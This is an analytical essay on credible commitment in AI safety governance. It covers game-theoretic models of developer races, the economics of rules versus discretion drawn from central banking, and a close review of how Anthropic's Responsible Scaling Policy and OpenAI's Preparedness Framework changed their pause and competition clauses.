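A careful developer facing a careless one wins nothing. When the chance of disaster is 60%, both developers do better if both are careful, but either can gain by being careless while the other is careful. When the chance is 20%, both do better if both are careless, because they reach prizes sooner and disasters are uncommon.

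If *s* is the speed of a careless developer and *p* is the chance of disaster, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or about 33% here. Caution spreads by itself only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. At this second threshold, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless does equally well whether it is careful or careless itself. Between 33% and 78%, developers tend to become careless even though they would all be better off if they were all careful. They need outside pressure only in this range.

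A regulator may not know which range applies. The danger of a new technology often becomes clear only after people are using it widely, when it is harder to control. A penalty on all careless developers may therefore deter risks worth taking.

Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to commit. Before the race, each of the two developers says whether it is willing to be careful in every round, and the agreement takes effect only if both are willing. A developer that refuses can be careless without punishment, but one that agrees and then breaks its word loses speed. In one version the other developer imposes this penalty and loses some speed itself, and in another an outside institution imposes it.

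| Strategy | Willing to commit? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Is careful if the rival also commits and careless otherwise; punishes a rival that cheats |
| Non-punisher | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Commits, then is careless |
| Open risk-taker | No | Is careless |
| Careful outsider | No | Is careful anyway |

Developers in a population of 100 meet in pairs and tend to copy those that are doing better. Han and colleagues calculated that, in the long run, open risk-takers would be most common at low risk, enforcers in the lower part of the middle range, and careful outsiders above that. In each case the result was close to the best one for the developers as a group. The version with an outside institution has no enforcers.

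Penalties on everyone did worse than voluntary commitments in two situations. When developers could punish a rival severely while losing little themselves, they suppressed much of the risk-taking that would have benefited them all. When punishment hurt the punisher as much as the offender, a lot of harmful carelessness remained. Once the chance of disaster reached about 75%, developers were mostly careful under either system, and commitments added little. The pattern was similar when an outside institution did the punishing, although a weaker penalty reduced the harm from over-regulation and also did less to prevent carelessness in the middle range.

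The commitments work because refusing to sign brings no advantage over an enforcer. With a 60% chance of disaster, two enforcers are careful and get 50 each. When an enforcer meets an open risk-taker, both are careless and get 30 each. Punishment is therefore needed only against cheats. In one case that Han and colleagues examined, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer finishes first. In another, it cuts the enforcer's speed from 1 to 0, so the cheat wins at 0.5. Cheats appeared in the population when punishment was this inefficient.

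The case for letting developers opt out depends on who bears the harm. In the model, a disaster destroys the careless developer's winnings and hurts nobody else. With a 20% chance of disaster, two careless developers together earn 120 per round and two careful ones earn 100. If each disaster also caused outsiders damage worth two thirds of the prize, that advantage would disappear. For dangers that fall mainly on the public, a penalty that applies to every developer is therefore much easier to defend than it is in the model. The developers also have to notice each other's breaches, and a real fine does not necessarily slow a competitor down. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts or damage to the offender's public reputation.

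Under the proposed Windfall Clause, developers would agree in advance to share a large part of any enormous profit with society. Because they would keep less of it, they would have less reason to cheat.

### Handing the decision over

Rogoff's conservative central banker keeps inflation low because he wants to, so nobody needs to penalise him for failing. A company can similarly hand safety decisions to a board that gains nothing from the next release, and some AI companies use special share classes or trusts to give outsiders a say over directors. Whoever receives the decision needs different interests from the people tempted to break the promise, and enough information and authority to act on those interests. The arrangement can fail if the new decision-maker gradually adopts the outlook of those people, or if they withhold information or take the decision back.

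That last possibility is the basis of McCallum's objection to delegation in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He treated the government and the central bank as a single body, which has the same trouble committing itself however it divides the work. *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* applies his argument to contracts that reward or penalise a central banker according to the inflation rate. The government has to enforce such a contract, and it still has the same reasons to want high inflation.

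McCallum also doubted that the problem is as common as economists suppose. A central bank chooses its average rate of inflation separately from its response to recessions, so it can respond strongly to each recession and still keep average inflation low. It can resist the temptation to inflate even when no rule requires it to. That may well describe some central banks, but it gives outsiders no way to tell in advance which institutions will show restraint.

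The objection is strongest when the government can take its power back immediately and lose nothing by doing so. In the Barro–Gordon example, the government gains 9 by surprising the public with 3% inflation. If it loses nothing by overruling the bank, people expect it to do so, and the bank's independence achieves nothing. But if the government would lose more than 9 by overruling the bank, perhaps through a public quarrel or a lost vote, it will leave the bank alone.

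Delay can make a promise hold even without a penalty, which is why Kydland and Prescott proposed a two-year wait before new rules take effect. A year of public debate before any change to the central bank's statute would likewise remove the surprise. For an AI company, delay helps most when the temptation is brief. If a rival is two months ahead and dismissing the safety board takes six months, the reason for dismissing it may be gone before the company can act. A six-month delay makes little difference if investors have been pressing for faster releases for three years.

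A promise may also hold because more people must agree to reverse it. Keefer and Stasavage (1998), in *When does delegation improve credibility?*, argued that checks and balances prevent any single actor from overriding a central bank. They expected independence to add most credibility where political instability is moderate and the parties' views are far apart, since parties that disagree strongly are less likely to join forces against the bank. They found support for this in data from developed and developing countries. A later paper, *The limits of delegation*, found that politicians are also less likely to replace central bank governors when several political actors have a veto.

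McCallum was right to object that governments can take back power they have delegated. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (Bodea, 2022) describes countries that have done so to different degrees. Delegation may still be useful, but anyone assessing an independent safety body should look at how it can be abolished, including who can start the process, how long it takes and whether the public would find out.

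### Requiring other people's consent

Giving others a veto protects a promise even if the person who made it later wants to break it. This works best when the veto holders face different pressures. Suppose three people must agree before a company can drop a safety rule, and each has a 30% chance of agreeing in a competitive year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the same investor appointed all three and they always vote together, the chance is still 30%, the same as with one veto holder. The company must also be unable to replace a veto holder who refuses.

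Vetoes protect bad rules as effectively as good ones. A veto holder can demand a favour in return for agreeing to a change that everyone thinks is sensible, and adding more veto holders makes this more likely. Veto holders can also sell their consent, like the third party in Schelling's house sale.

It also matters whether an arrangement requires consent to change a rule or to continue an activity. If three governments must all agree to loosen a rule, any one of them can keep it in place, but if all three must approve each large training run, any one of them can stop AI development. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that could require signatures from several states either to update the rules or to permit particular runs. They also explain that a remote "off switch" for chips has to be a licence that expires, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a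 signal telling it to stop, but cannot forge the signature it needs to continue. If the authorities deadlocked over renewing such a licence, the chips would stop just as if the authorities had decided to shut them down.

### When others have reason to believe a promise

For a promise to be credible, other people must be able to observe the commitment and whether the party is keeping it. Breaking the promise must also harm the party more than it benefits it when it is tempted to do so, which may be years after the penalty was calculated.

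A promise that is easy to check can sometimes hold even where institutions are weak. *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments* compares independent central banks with exchange-rate pegs, which are government promises to fix a currency's value against another. Anyone can check the exchange rate, but a rise in inflation may come from government policy or from an outside shock. The paper argues that pegs should do more to reduce inflation when the public can't easily tell which is the cause. It also argues that multiple veto players are crucial to an independent central bank but make no difference to a peg. An AI developer could similarly promise to "test thoroughly" or promise to release no model until a named outsider has published a report on it, and anyone can check whether it has kept the second promise.

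Better observation can also reduce what a party gains from a breach. A simple model by Petrie and colleagues suggests that an agreement between states on AI development would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and states valued winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

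A rough calculation gives a similar threshold if keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe 0. With a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 75% chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If the others are slow to notice and the chance of winning rises to 90%, a breach is worth about 1.2 and the state has a reason to cheat. If they notice quickly enough to hold the chance to 50%, a breach is worth about 0.7.

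## Calculating when a rule beats discretion

Whether to write a binding rule depends on how wrong the rule may turn out to be and how far the later decision-maker's wishes will differ from those of the people writing it. Economists have studied this as a problem of delegation, in which one person leaves a decision to someone who knows more but wants something different. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* is an early work, and later economists solved a simple version of the problem exactly.

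### A fixed rule against discretion

Suppose a developer will have to decide, some years from now, how much risk to take with a new model. The choice lies on a scale from 0, the most cautious level that could turn out to be right, to 1, the most permissive. The right level is θ (theta). The people writing a safety rule today don't know θ and think every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Whoever runs the developer when the decision is made will know it.

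The loss from a choice is the square of its distance from θ. Missing by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 and missing by 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16, whether the choice was too cautious or too risky. The later decision-maker measures losses the same way, but from θ + *b*. The bias, *b*, is the gap between what they will choose and what the people who wrote the rule would want in the same circumstances. With a bias of 0.4, they choose 0.7 when 0.3 would be right. When θ is 0.8, they choose 1.2, which no circumstances could justify.

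Outsiders cannot check θ, even afterwards. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) point out in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* that if an outsider could verify the circumstances, a contract could depend on them and temptation would no longer matter. A regulator with a fully reliable test of a model's danger could likewise write a rule that depends on the result. Choosing between a rule and discretion becomes difficult when somebody has to judge the danger instead.

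Under discretion, the choice misses by *b* every time, so the loss is *b*². Under a fixed rule, the miss depends on θ, and setting the rule at the average, 0.5, minimizes the loss. If a choice stays fixed while θ runs from a distance *u* below it to a distance *v* above it, the loss is (*u*³ + *v*³)/3, a formula the examples below also use. Here both distances are 0.5, so the loss is (0.125 + 0.125)/3 = 1/12, or about 0.083, which is the variance of θ.

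The fixed rule therefore does better when *b*² is greater than 1/12, which means a bias above about 0.29. At a bias of 0.4, the loss is 0.160 under discretion and 0.083 under the rule. At a bias of 0.2, the loss under discretion is 0.040, less than half the loss under the rule.

The same comparison works if some values of θ are more likely than others. A rule set at the average beats discretion when the bias is larger than the standard deviation of the right level. If θ were known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely, the standard deviation would be about 0.058, and even a bias of 0.06 would justify a fixed rule. Amador and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model, where the best amount of flexibility falls as the disagreement grows relative to the spread of possible circumstances.

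### An exit at a price

A fixed rule does most harm when θ is far from 0.5, so the rule could include an escape clause, a provision that allows departure from it on stated conditions or at a stated price. Suppose the bias is 0.4 and the developer may leave the rule by paying 0.64, in the same units as the losses. If the developer stays at 0.5, its own loss is the square of θ + 0.4 − 0.5, or (θ − 0.1)². The developer gains by leaving only when this loss exceeds 0.64, which happens when θ is above 0.9.

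When θ is below 0.9, the rule holds and the formula gives (0.5³ + 0.4³)/3, or 0.063. In the remaining tenth of cases, the developer leaves and overshoots by 0.4, which adds 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.016. The total is 0.079, slightly better than under the rule without an exit.

This calculation treats the price as a transfer, such as a payment into a public fund, which costs the developer money but leaves society no worse off. If the developer must instead waste resources to exit, society also loses 0.1 × 0.64, and the total rises to 0.143, which is far worse than having no exit.

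At a price of 0.64, the developer leaves only when θ is above 0.9, which is exactly when its own choice would be less wrong than the rule. At θ = 0.9 the two are equally bad, because the rule is 0.4 too low and the developer's choice would be 0.4 too high. A lower price can make the rule with an exit worse than the plain rule. At a price of 0.25, the developer leaves whenever θ is above 0.6, and the loss is 0.106. The exit improves on the plain rule only at prices between about 0.48 and 0.81, and above 0.81 the developer never uses it.

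Lohmann worked out a version of this for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In the model, a government appoints a conservative central banker, as Rogoff had proposed, but can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. When an extreme shock arrives, the threat of dismissal forces the banker to accommodate it. In an ordinary slowdown, the government leaves the banker alone because dismissal would do it more harm than good.

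A commitment is stronger when breaking it carries a larger penalty, but *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives that penalty as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments in exchange-rate policy. The expectation that an exit will be used can also lead to its use. If investors expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate, they sell the currency, which makes the rate more expensive to defend. Similarly, a rival that expects a developer to use its escape clause might speed up, giving the developer more reason to use it. The simple model leaves this out because nobody in it reacts to the rule.

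### A ceiling with freedom below it

The developer is always biased towards too much risk, so a rule that also stops the developer from being more cautious than 0.5 makes little sense. The rule can instead set a ceiling and let the developer choose anything below it.

The best ceiling depends only on the cases in which it binds. A ceiling *c* binds when θ + *b* is above *c*, which means θ lies between *c* − *b* and 1. Within this range the developer always ends up at *c*, as if under a fixed rule, and the best fixed rule is the average of the range, (1 + *c* − *b*)/2. Setting *c* equal to this average gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

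At a bias of 0.4 the ceiling is 0.6. When θ is below 0.2, the developer chooses freely and overshoots by 0.4, which contributes 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.032. When θ is between 0.2 and 1, the developer chooses 0.6, and the formula gives (0.4³ + 0.4³)/3, or about 0.043. The total is 0.075, compared with 0.083 for the fixed rule. The developer also prefers the ceiling, because its average loss, measured from its own preferred level, is 0.171 under the ceiling and 0.243 under the fixed rule. The two sides should therefore find the ceiling easier to agree on.

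At a bias of 0.2 the ceiling rises to 0.8. The developer is free while θ is below 0.6, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04, or 0.024. The remaining cases contribute (0.2³ + 0.2³)/3, or about 0.005, for a total of 0.029. The ceiling therefore beats discretion, which easily beat the fixed rule at this bias.

For any bias *b* up to one half, the loss under the best ceiling is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, which is always less than the *b*² under discretion. The saving is small when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.05, the ceiling removes only about 7% of an already small loss. At a bias of one half, the best ceiling is 0.5 and binds in every case, so it is the same as the fixed rule.

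Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that no other binding rule does better than the ceiling in this model unless it uses payments between the parties. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, had already identified the ceiling as the best rule that doesn't involve chance, and Goltsman and colleagues show that adding chance does not help. Their proof also shows that escape clauses that work by waste can't do better, because unpredictability in the model hurts both sides equally, just as a wasted payment does.

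They also considered what happens if the uninformed party keeps the decision but listens to the informed one. This resembles a regulator that sets the risk level itself after hearing the developer's account, which the developer will exaggerate. Even with the best neutral mediator between them, the loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3, where *b* is the developer's bias. At a bias of 0.2 the loss is 0.053, which is worse than letting the biased developer decide, because so much of the developer's information is lost. Above a bias of one half, the regulator gains nothing from listening to the developer.

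| Arrangement | Loss at bias 0.4 | Loss at bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| Fixed rule at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Regulator decides after mediated talks | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| Fixed rule with a well-priced exit | 0.079 | 0.056 |
| Best ceiling, freedom below it | 0.075 | 0.029 |

(The exit price is 0.64 in the first column and 0.16 in the second.)

The exit does somewhat better when combined with a ceiling. With a bias of 0.4, a ceiling of 0.5 and an exit at 0.64, the loss is 0.075, the same as for a ceiling of 0.6 with no exit. Rule-makers can therefore choose between a stricter ceiling that a developer may pay to exceed and a looser one with no exit.

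### Ceilings in richer models

The ceiling also appears in more detailed economic models. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) describes a central bank that has private information about the state of the economy and is also tempted to create surprise inflation, as in the Barro–Gordon model. The bank can claim in every period that conditions justify a stimulus. The best arrangement is a legal cap on inflation. The more severe the time inconsistency and the less important the bank's private information, the tighter the cap should be, to the point where the bank has no discretion.

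Athey and colleagues found that, under fairly standard conditions, there is no benefit in making the cap depend on the bank's record, for example by making it harder for a bank to plead special circumstances if it has often done so before. Punishing the bank means accepting worse policy later, which also hurts the public, and the gain from more honest behaviour does not make up for that harm. They also gave two examples in which their conditions fail and a cap that depends on past behaviour does better. Their result assumes that the bank's private information in one period is unrelated to its information in the last. Halac and Yared dropped a similar assumption in a study of government spending rules, by letting shocks persist from one period to the next. Persistence seems the more realistic assumption for AI, since a model's dangers don't change at random from year to year.

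Amador and colleagues studied a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend, and who expects to learn something relevant, such as how urgently they need money, before deciding how much to spend. The researchers found that the best commitment always includes a minimum level of savings, which amounts to a ceiling on spending. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum and the more often it limits spending. They apply the same reasoning to constitutional caps on spending by governments that like to spend more than citizens want.

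Their explanation for the ceiling also applies to the developer. A developer who wants a moderately high level might have a good reason, because some value of θ would justify it, but no value of θ justifies a level above 1. With a bias of 0.4, the developer wants a level above 1 whenever θ is above 0.6, and by the same explanation flexibility has no value in those cases. The best ceiling is well below 1 because bias still explains more of the demand than need does at levels just below 1.

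A ceiling alone is not always enough. If moderate needs are much more common than high ones, banning a middle band of choices can help. Some people who would have chosen from that band then move down and others move up, and the ban helps if enough move down. For a safety rule, this could mean allowing a small trial or a full release with every safeguard, and nothing in between. Amador and colleagues give an exact condition for when a simple minimum is all that is needed, and it holds for most distributions when temptation is mild. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, likewise find that a single unbroken range of permitted choices is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

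Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the 2006 results. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", a deliberately wasteful penalty attached to some choices, and that this penalty can fall on the people with the most urgent need. The case for a ceiling therefore rules out wasteful penalties in the simple model, but not in every setting.

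### When the authors get the rule wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the drafters put the rule exactly where it should be, given what they knew. A drafting error, *m*, is the gap between the rule as written and the rule that would have been right on average. A fixed rule at 0.5 + *m* has an expected loss of 1/12 + *m*². At a bias of 0.4, it does worse than discretion once *m*² exceeds 0.160 − 0.083, which means an error of more than about 0.28 in either direction.

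With both errors included, a fixed rule beats discretion when *b*² is greater than 1/12 + *m*². More bias strengthens the case for the rule, and more drafting error weakens it. When bias is below 0.29, even a perfectly drafted fixed rule does worse than discretion.

A ceiling that is too high binds less often but never does worse than discretion, while one that is too low can do worse. At a bias of 0.4, the ceiling would have to be about 0.22 instead of 0.6 before discretion did better. At a bias of 0.2, there is less to gain from a ceiling and so less room for error. Setting it at 0.6 instead of 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.040, exactly the same as discretion. Authors who expect only a modest bias should therefore lean towards a loose ceiling.

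### Putting numbers on a safety rule

Suppose a rule forbids a developer from releasing a model with only ordinary safeguards if the model scores above some limit on a test of cyberattack skills. The people writing the rule think the right limit could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Then 40% is 0 on the scale, 80% is 1, and each 0.1 is four percentage points. A fixed limit of 60% beats discretion if later managers would set the limit more than about 12 points too high.

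The spread of θ measures how much the people writing the rule have yet to learn. They could estimate it by asking experts for the range in which the right limit might fall, or by looking at how far well-informed people have had to move similar limits before. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, which would make a fixed rule look better than it is.

Bias is harder to measure because it can't be inferred from the developer's choices alone. A developer whose choices range from 0.4 to 1.4 may have a bias of 0.4, or it may be unbiased and face conditions that justify more risk than expected. Amador and colleagues face the same problem. In their model, people's unrestricted choices show how their needs vary, but only to someone who already knows how strong the temptation is. Measuring bias therefore requires an outside comparison. One such comparison is to give reviewers with no stake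 in the company the evidence from past release decisions and compare the limits they set with those its managers chose. This measures the bias of today's managers, but their successors may be more biased.

The company could estimate drafting error by having several teams write the rule separately from the same brief. The spread between their versions is a minimum estimate of the error, since it excludes any mistake that all the teams make. Reviewing rules written a few years earlier would catch some of these shared mistakes.

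Such estimates will be rough. Suppose reviewers look at ten past decisions and find that managers went too far by 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between cases. The standard error is 0.2 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.06, so the true bias could easily be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.38. That is too wide to choose between discretion and a fixed rule, but it may be enough to choose a ceiling. A ceiling of 0.75 would cost 0.0149 if the bias were 0.12, when discretion would cost 0.0144. If the bias were 0.38, it would cost 0.077 and discretion 0.144. (The ten decisions are invented.)

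### Where the model misleads

Squared loss understates catastrophe. It treats too much caution as exactly as bad as too much risk, and it makes the best fixed rule depend only on the average. *Optimal Policy with Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Svensson, 2010) describes the same property in standard monetary policy, where a central bank need only consider its average forecast, however uncertain that forecast is. If overshooting is instead penalized four times as heavily as undershooting by the same distance, the best fixed rule falls from 0.5 to one third. The loss under that rule is about 0.148, while the loss under discretion is now 4*b*², so the rule is better at any bias above about 0.19 instead of 0.29. Even a fourfold penalty is mild for an irreversible disaster. Too much caution can also be catastrophic if it delays a defence against something worse, and in that case undershooting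 should carry the heavier penalty.

Bias may grow with time, as competition intensifies or new managers arrive, and a firm ceiling limits the resulting loss much better than a fixed exit price does. Suppose the arrangements were designed for a bias of 0.4 and it reaches 0.6. The loss under discretion is now 0.360. The loss under the fixed rule is still 0.083, and the loss under the ceiling of 0.6, which now binds in every case, is 0.093. But the developer now pays the exit price of 0.64 whenever θ is above 0.7, which raises the loss under that arrangement from 0.079 to 0.152.

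The people writing the rule may also learn more by waiting. Suppose θ stays the same for five years, and after the first year they will find out whether it lies in the lower or upper half of the scale. A fixed rule written now produces a loss of about 0.083 a year, or 0.417 over five years. If they wait, a year of discretion with a bias of 0.4 produces a loss of 0.160, and a rule set in the middle of the correct half then adds only about 0.021 a year, for a total of 0.243. But if they lose the power to write the rule in the meantime, discretion lasts all five years and the loss is 0.800. Waiting is better than fixing the rule now only if the chance of losing that power is below about 31%. Writing a rule now and replacing it after a year would reduce the total loss to 0.167, provided that they keep the power to replace it and their successors don't get that power.

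The model also assumes that the rule holds. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, study "quasi commitment", in which a central bank breaks its commitment with a fixed probability that the public knows. If a fixed rule has a one in four chance of giving way to discretion, its loss at a bias of 0.4 is three quarters of 0.083 plus one quarter of 0.160, or about 0.103. That is still less than the 0.160 loss under discretion alone. In practice, though, a rule is most likely to give way when the developer most wants to exceed it, and other people may have taken risks because they relied on it.

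## Company safety policies: promises the promisor can rewrite

Most frontier developers build their safety policies from rules of the same form. If a test shows that a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place and hold the model back until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explained these "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

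His main example is a model that could help a malicious person make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The rule applies if such a person, with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, would have a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of succeeding with the model's advice. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

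Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to give novices a laboratory and ask them to build a weapon, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test would probably fail the real one too, but a model that passes may still be harmless. Karnofsky therefore suggested making the safeguards compulsory when a model seems to be getting close to the dangerous capability. He thought such rules could appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, because those who expect them late or never would expect the rules to require little more than testing.

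An if-then commitment works best when outsiders can check whether its condition has been met, but in a company policy the developer usually chooses the test, interprets the result and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation and did not expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

The developer can also change the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing directors, before approving them, but it does not need the trust's consent. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences, but there is no waiting period. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between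 September 2023 and July 2026.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter security and controls on use. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet these requirements.

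This was a fairly demanding promise. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still about a factor of six short of the danger point. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

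The policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in some cases. If Anthropic concluded after a warning that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new test, amend the policy and carry on. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition was not an excuse because, according to a footnote, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous just because other companies' models posed the same dangers.

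Anthropic encouraged outsiders to take the pledge seriously. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said Anthropic hoped all frontier developers would adopt similar policies. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

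The next versions kept the pledge but loosened some of the rules around it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes several shortfalls it admitted after the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the promised buffer. Version 2.0, in October 2024, doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold.

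Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had led to rushed testing, and that the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Both are plausible examples of drafting error. But when a company misses its own deadline and then extends it, outsiders can't tell whether the deadline was foolish or merely inconvenient, although Anthropic did at least volunteer the information.

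Later changes were smaller. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the previous one. In May, the month Anthropic first applied the third safety level to a model, version 2.2 stopped requiring that level to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

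### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to advance the recommendations but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
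| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic stops training or delays release | Anthropic publishes its reasoning, and must delay only in two competitive situations |
| Rivals are less careful | This does not excuse a dangerous model | This can help to justify going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
| Standard for future models | Lists of safeguards, written one level ahead | A strong argument that the model is safe, recommended to all developers |

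Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most clearly from its own promises on models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it promises a list of security projects, extensive logging of its development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by acting alone.

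Anthropic still has two duties to delay. The first applies if it has or will soon have a model of this kind and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall standard.

The second condition resembles the enforcer's strategy in Han and colleagues' race, which is to be careful if the rival commits to care too. But it is harder to satisfy, because a single careless or secretive competitor releases Anthropic from the duty. If each competitor had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all of them would provide it would be 51% with three competitors and 33% with five. Neither duty covers a close race with one careless developer, which is where the 2023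 pledge would have been hardest to keep.

Version 3.0 also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and compared it with outsiders paid to do the same. Public goals can evidently lead a company to do safety work, although Anthropic judged its own success and the goal did not require it to give up a product.

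Some later amendments tightened the policy, while others loosened it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to share its fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the two duties do not cover. This is a statement of intention, so Anthropic remains free to decide against a pause after considering it.

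### Does a lone pause help?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

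Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He also argued that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is true of the 2024 and 2025 versions, in which a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 version's emergency clause was much narrower.

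Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record on safety policy, listed the abandoned pledge among company actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with its image. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin with his own list, which included the company's support for California's SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the company gave up a good deal by making such choices. Those choices are evidence about its current leaders, but the pledge would also have applied to their successors.

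A more direct reply to the company's argument is that Anthropic leads its rivals to race by racing to build more powerful systems itself, as Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He adds that Anthropic could still set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. If he is right, Anthropic would lose less influence by pausing than version 3.0 assumes, and its competitors might slow down too. If rivals would go just as fast without Anthropic, the company's argument is stronger. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, and the answer could differ between a two-month pause and a two-year one.

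The pledge may also have brought benefits that Anthropic could keep after dropping it. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. Nobody knows how many had the pause pledge in mind, but those who did had already accepted their jobs by 2026. Time inconsistency is a problem because people rely on promises in this way.

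The timing of the change supports both sides. Anthropic loosened the rule before a rival had forced the choice on it, which is better than discovering an objection to it in the middle of a race. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have required a pause, but it would have required a detailed case about the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals, so the old policy was becoming more demanding when the company replaced it.

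### Clauses about careless rivals

Escape clauses for competition were part of the thinking about company safety policies from early on. Karnofsky's 2024 paper suggested that a developer might reserve the right to stop following its commitments if someone who did not follow them was close to building more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later wrote such clauses, but with very different conditions.

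The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

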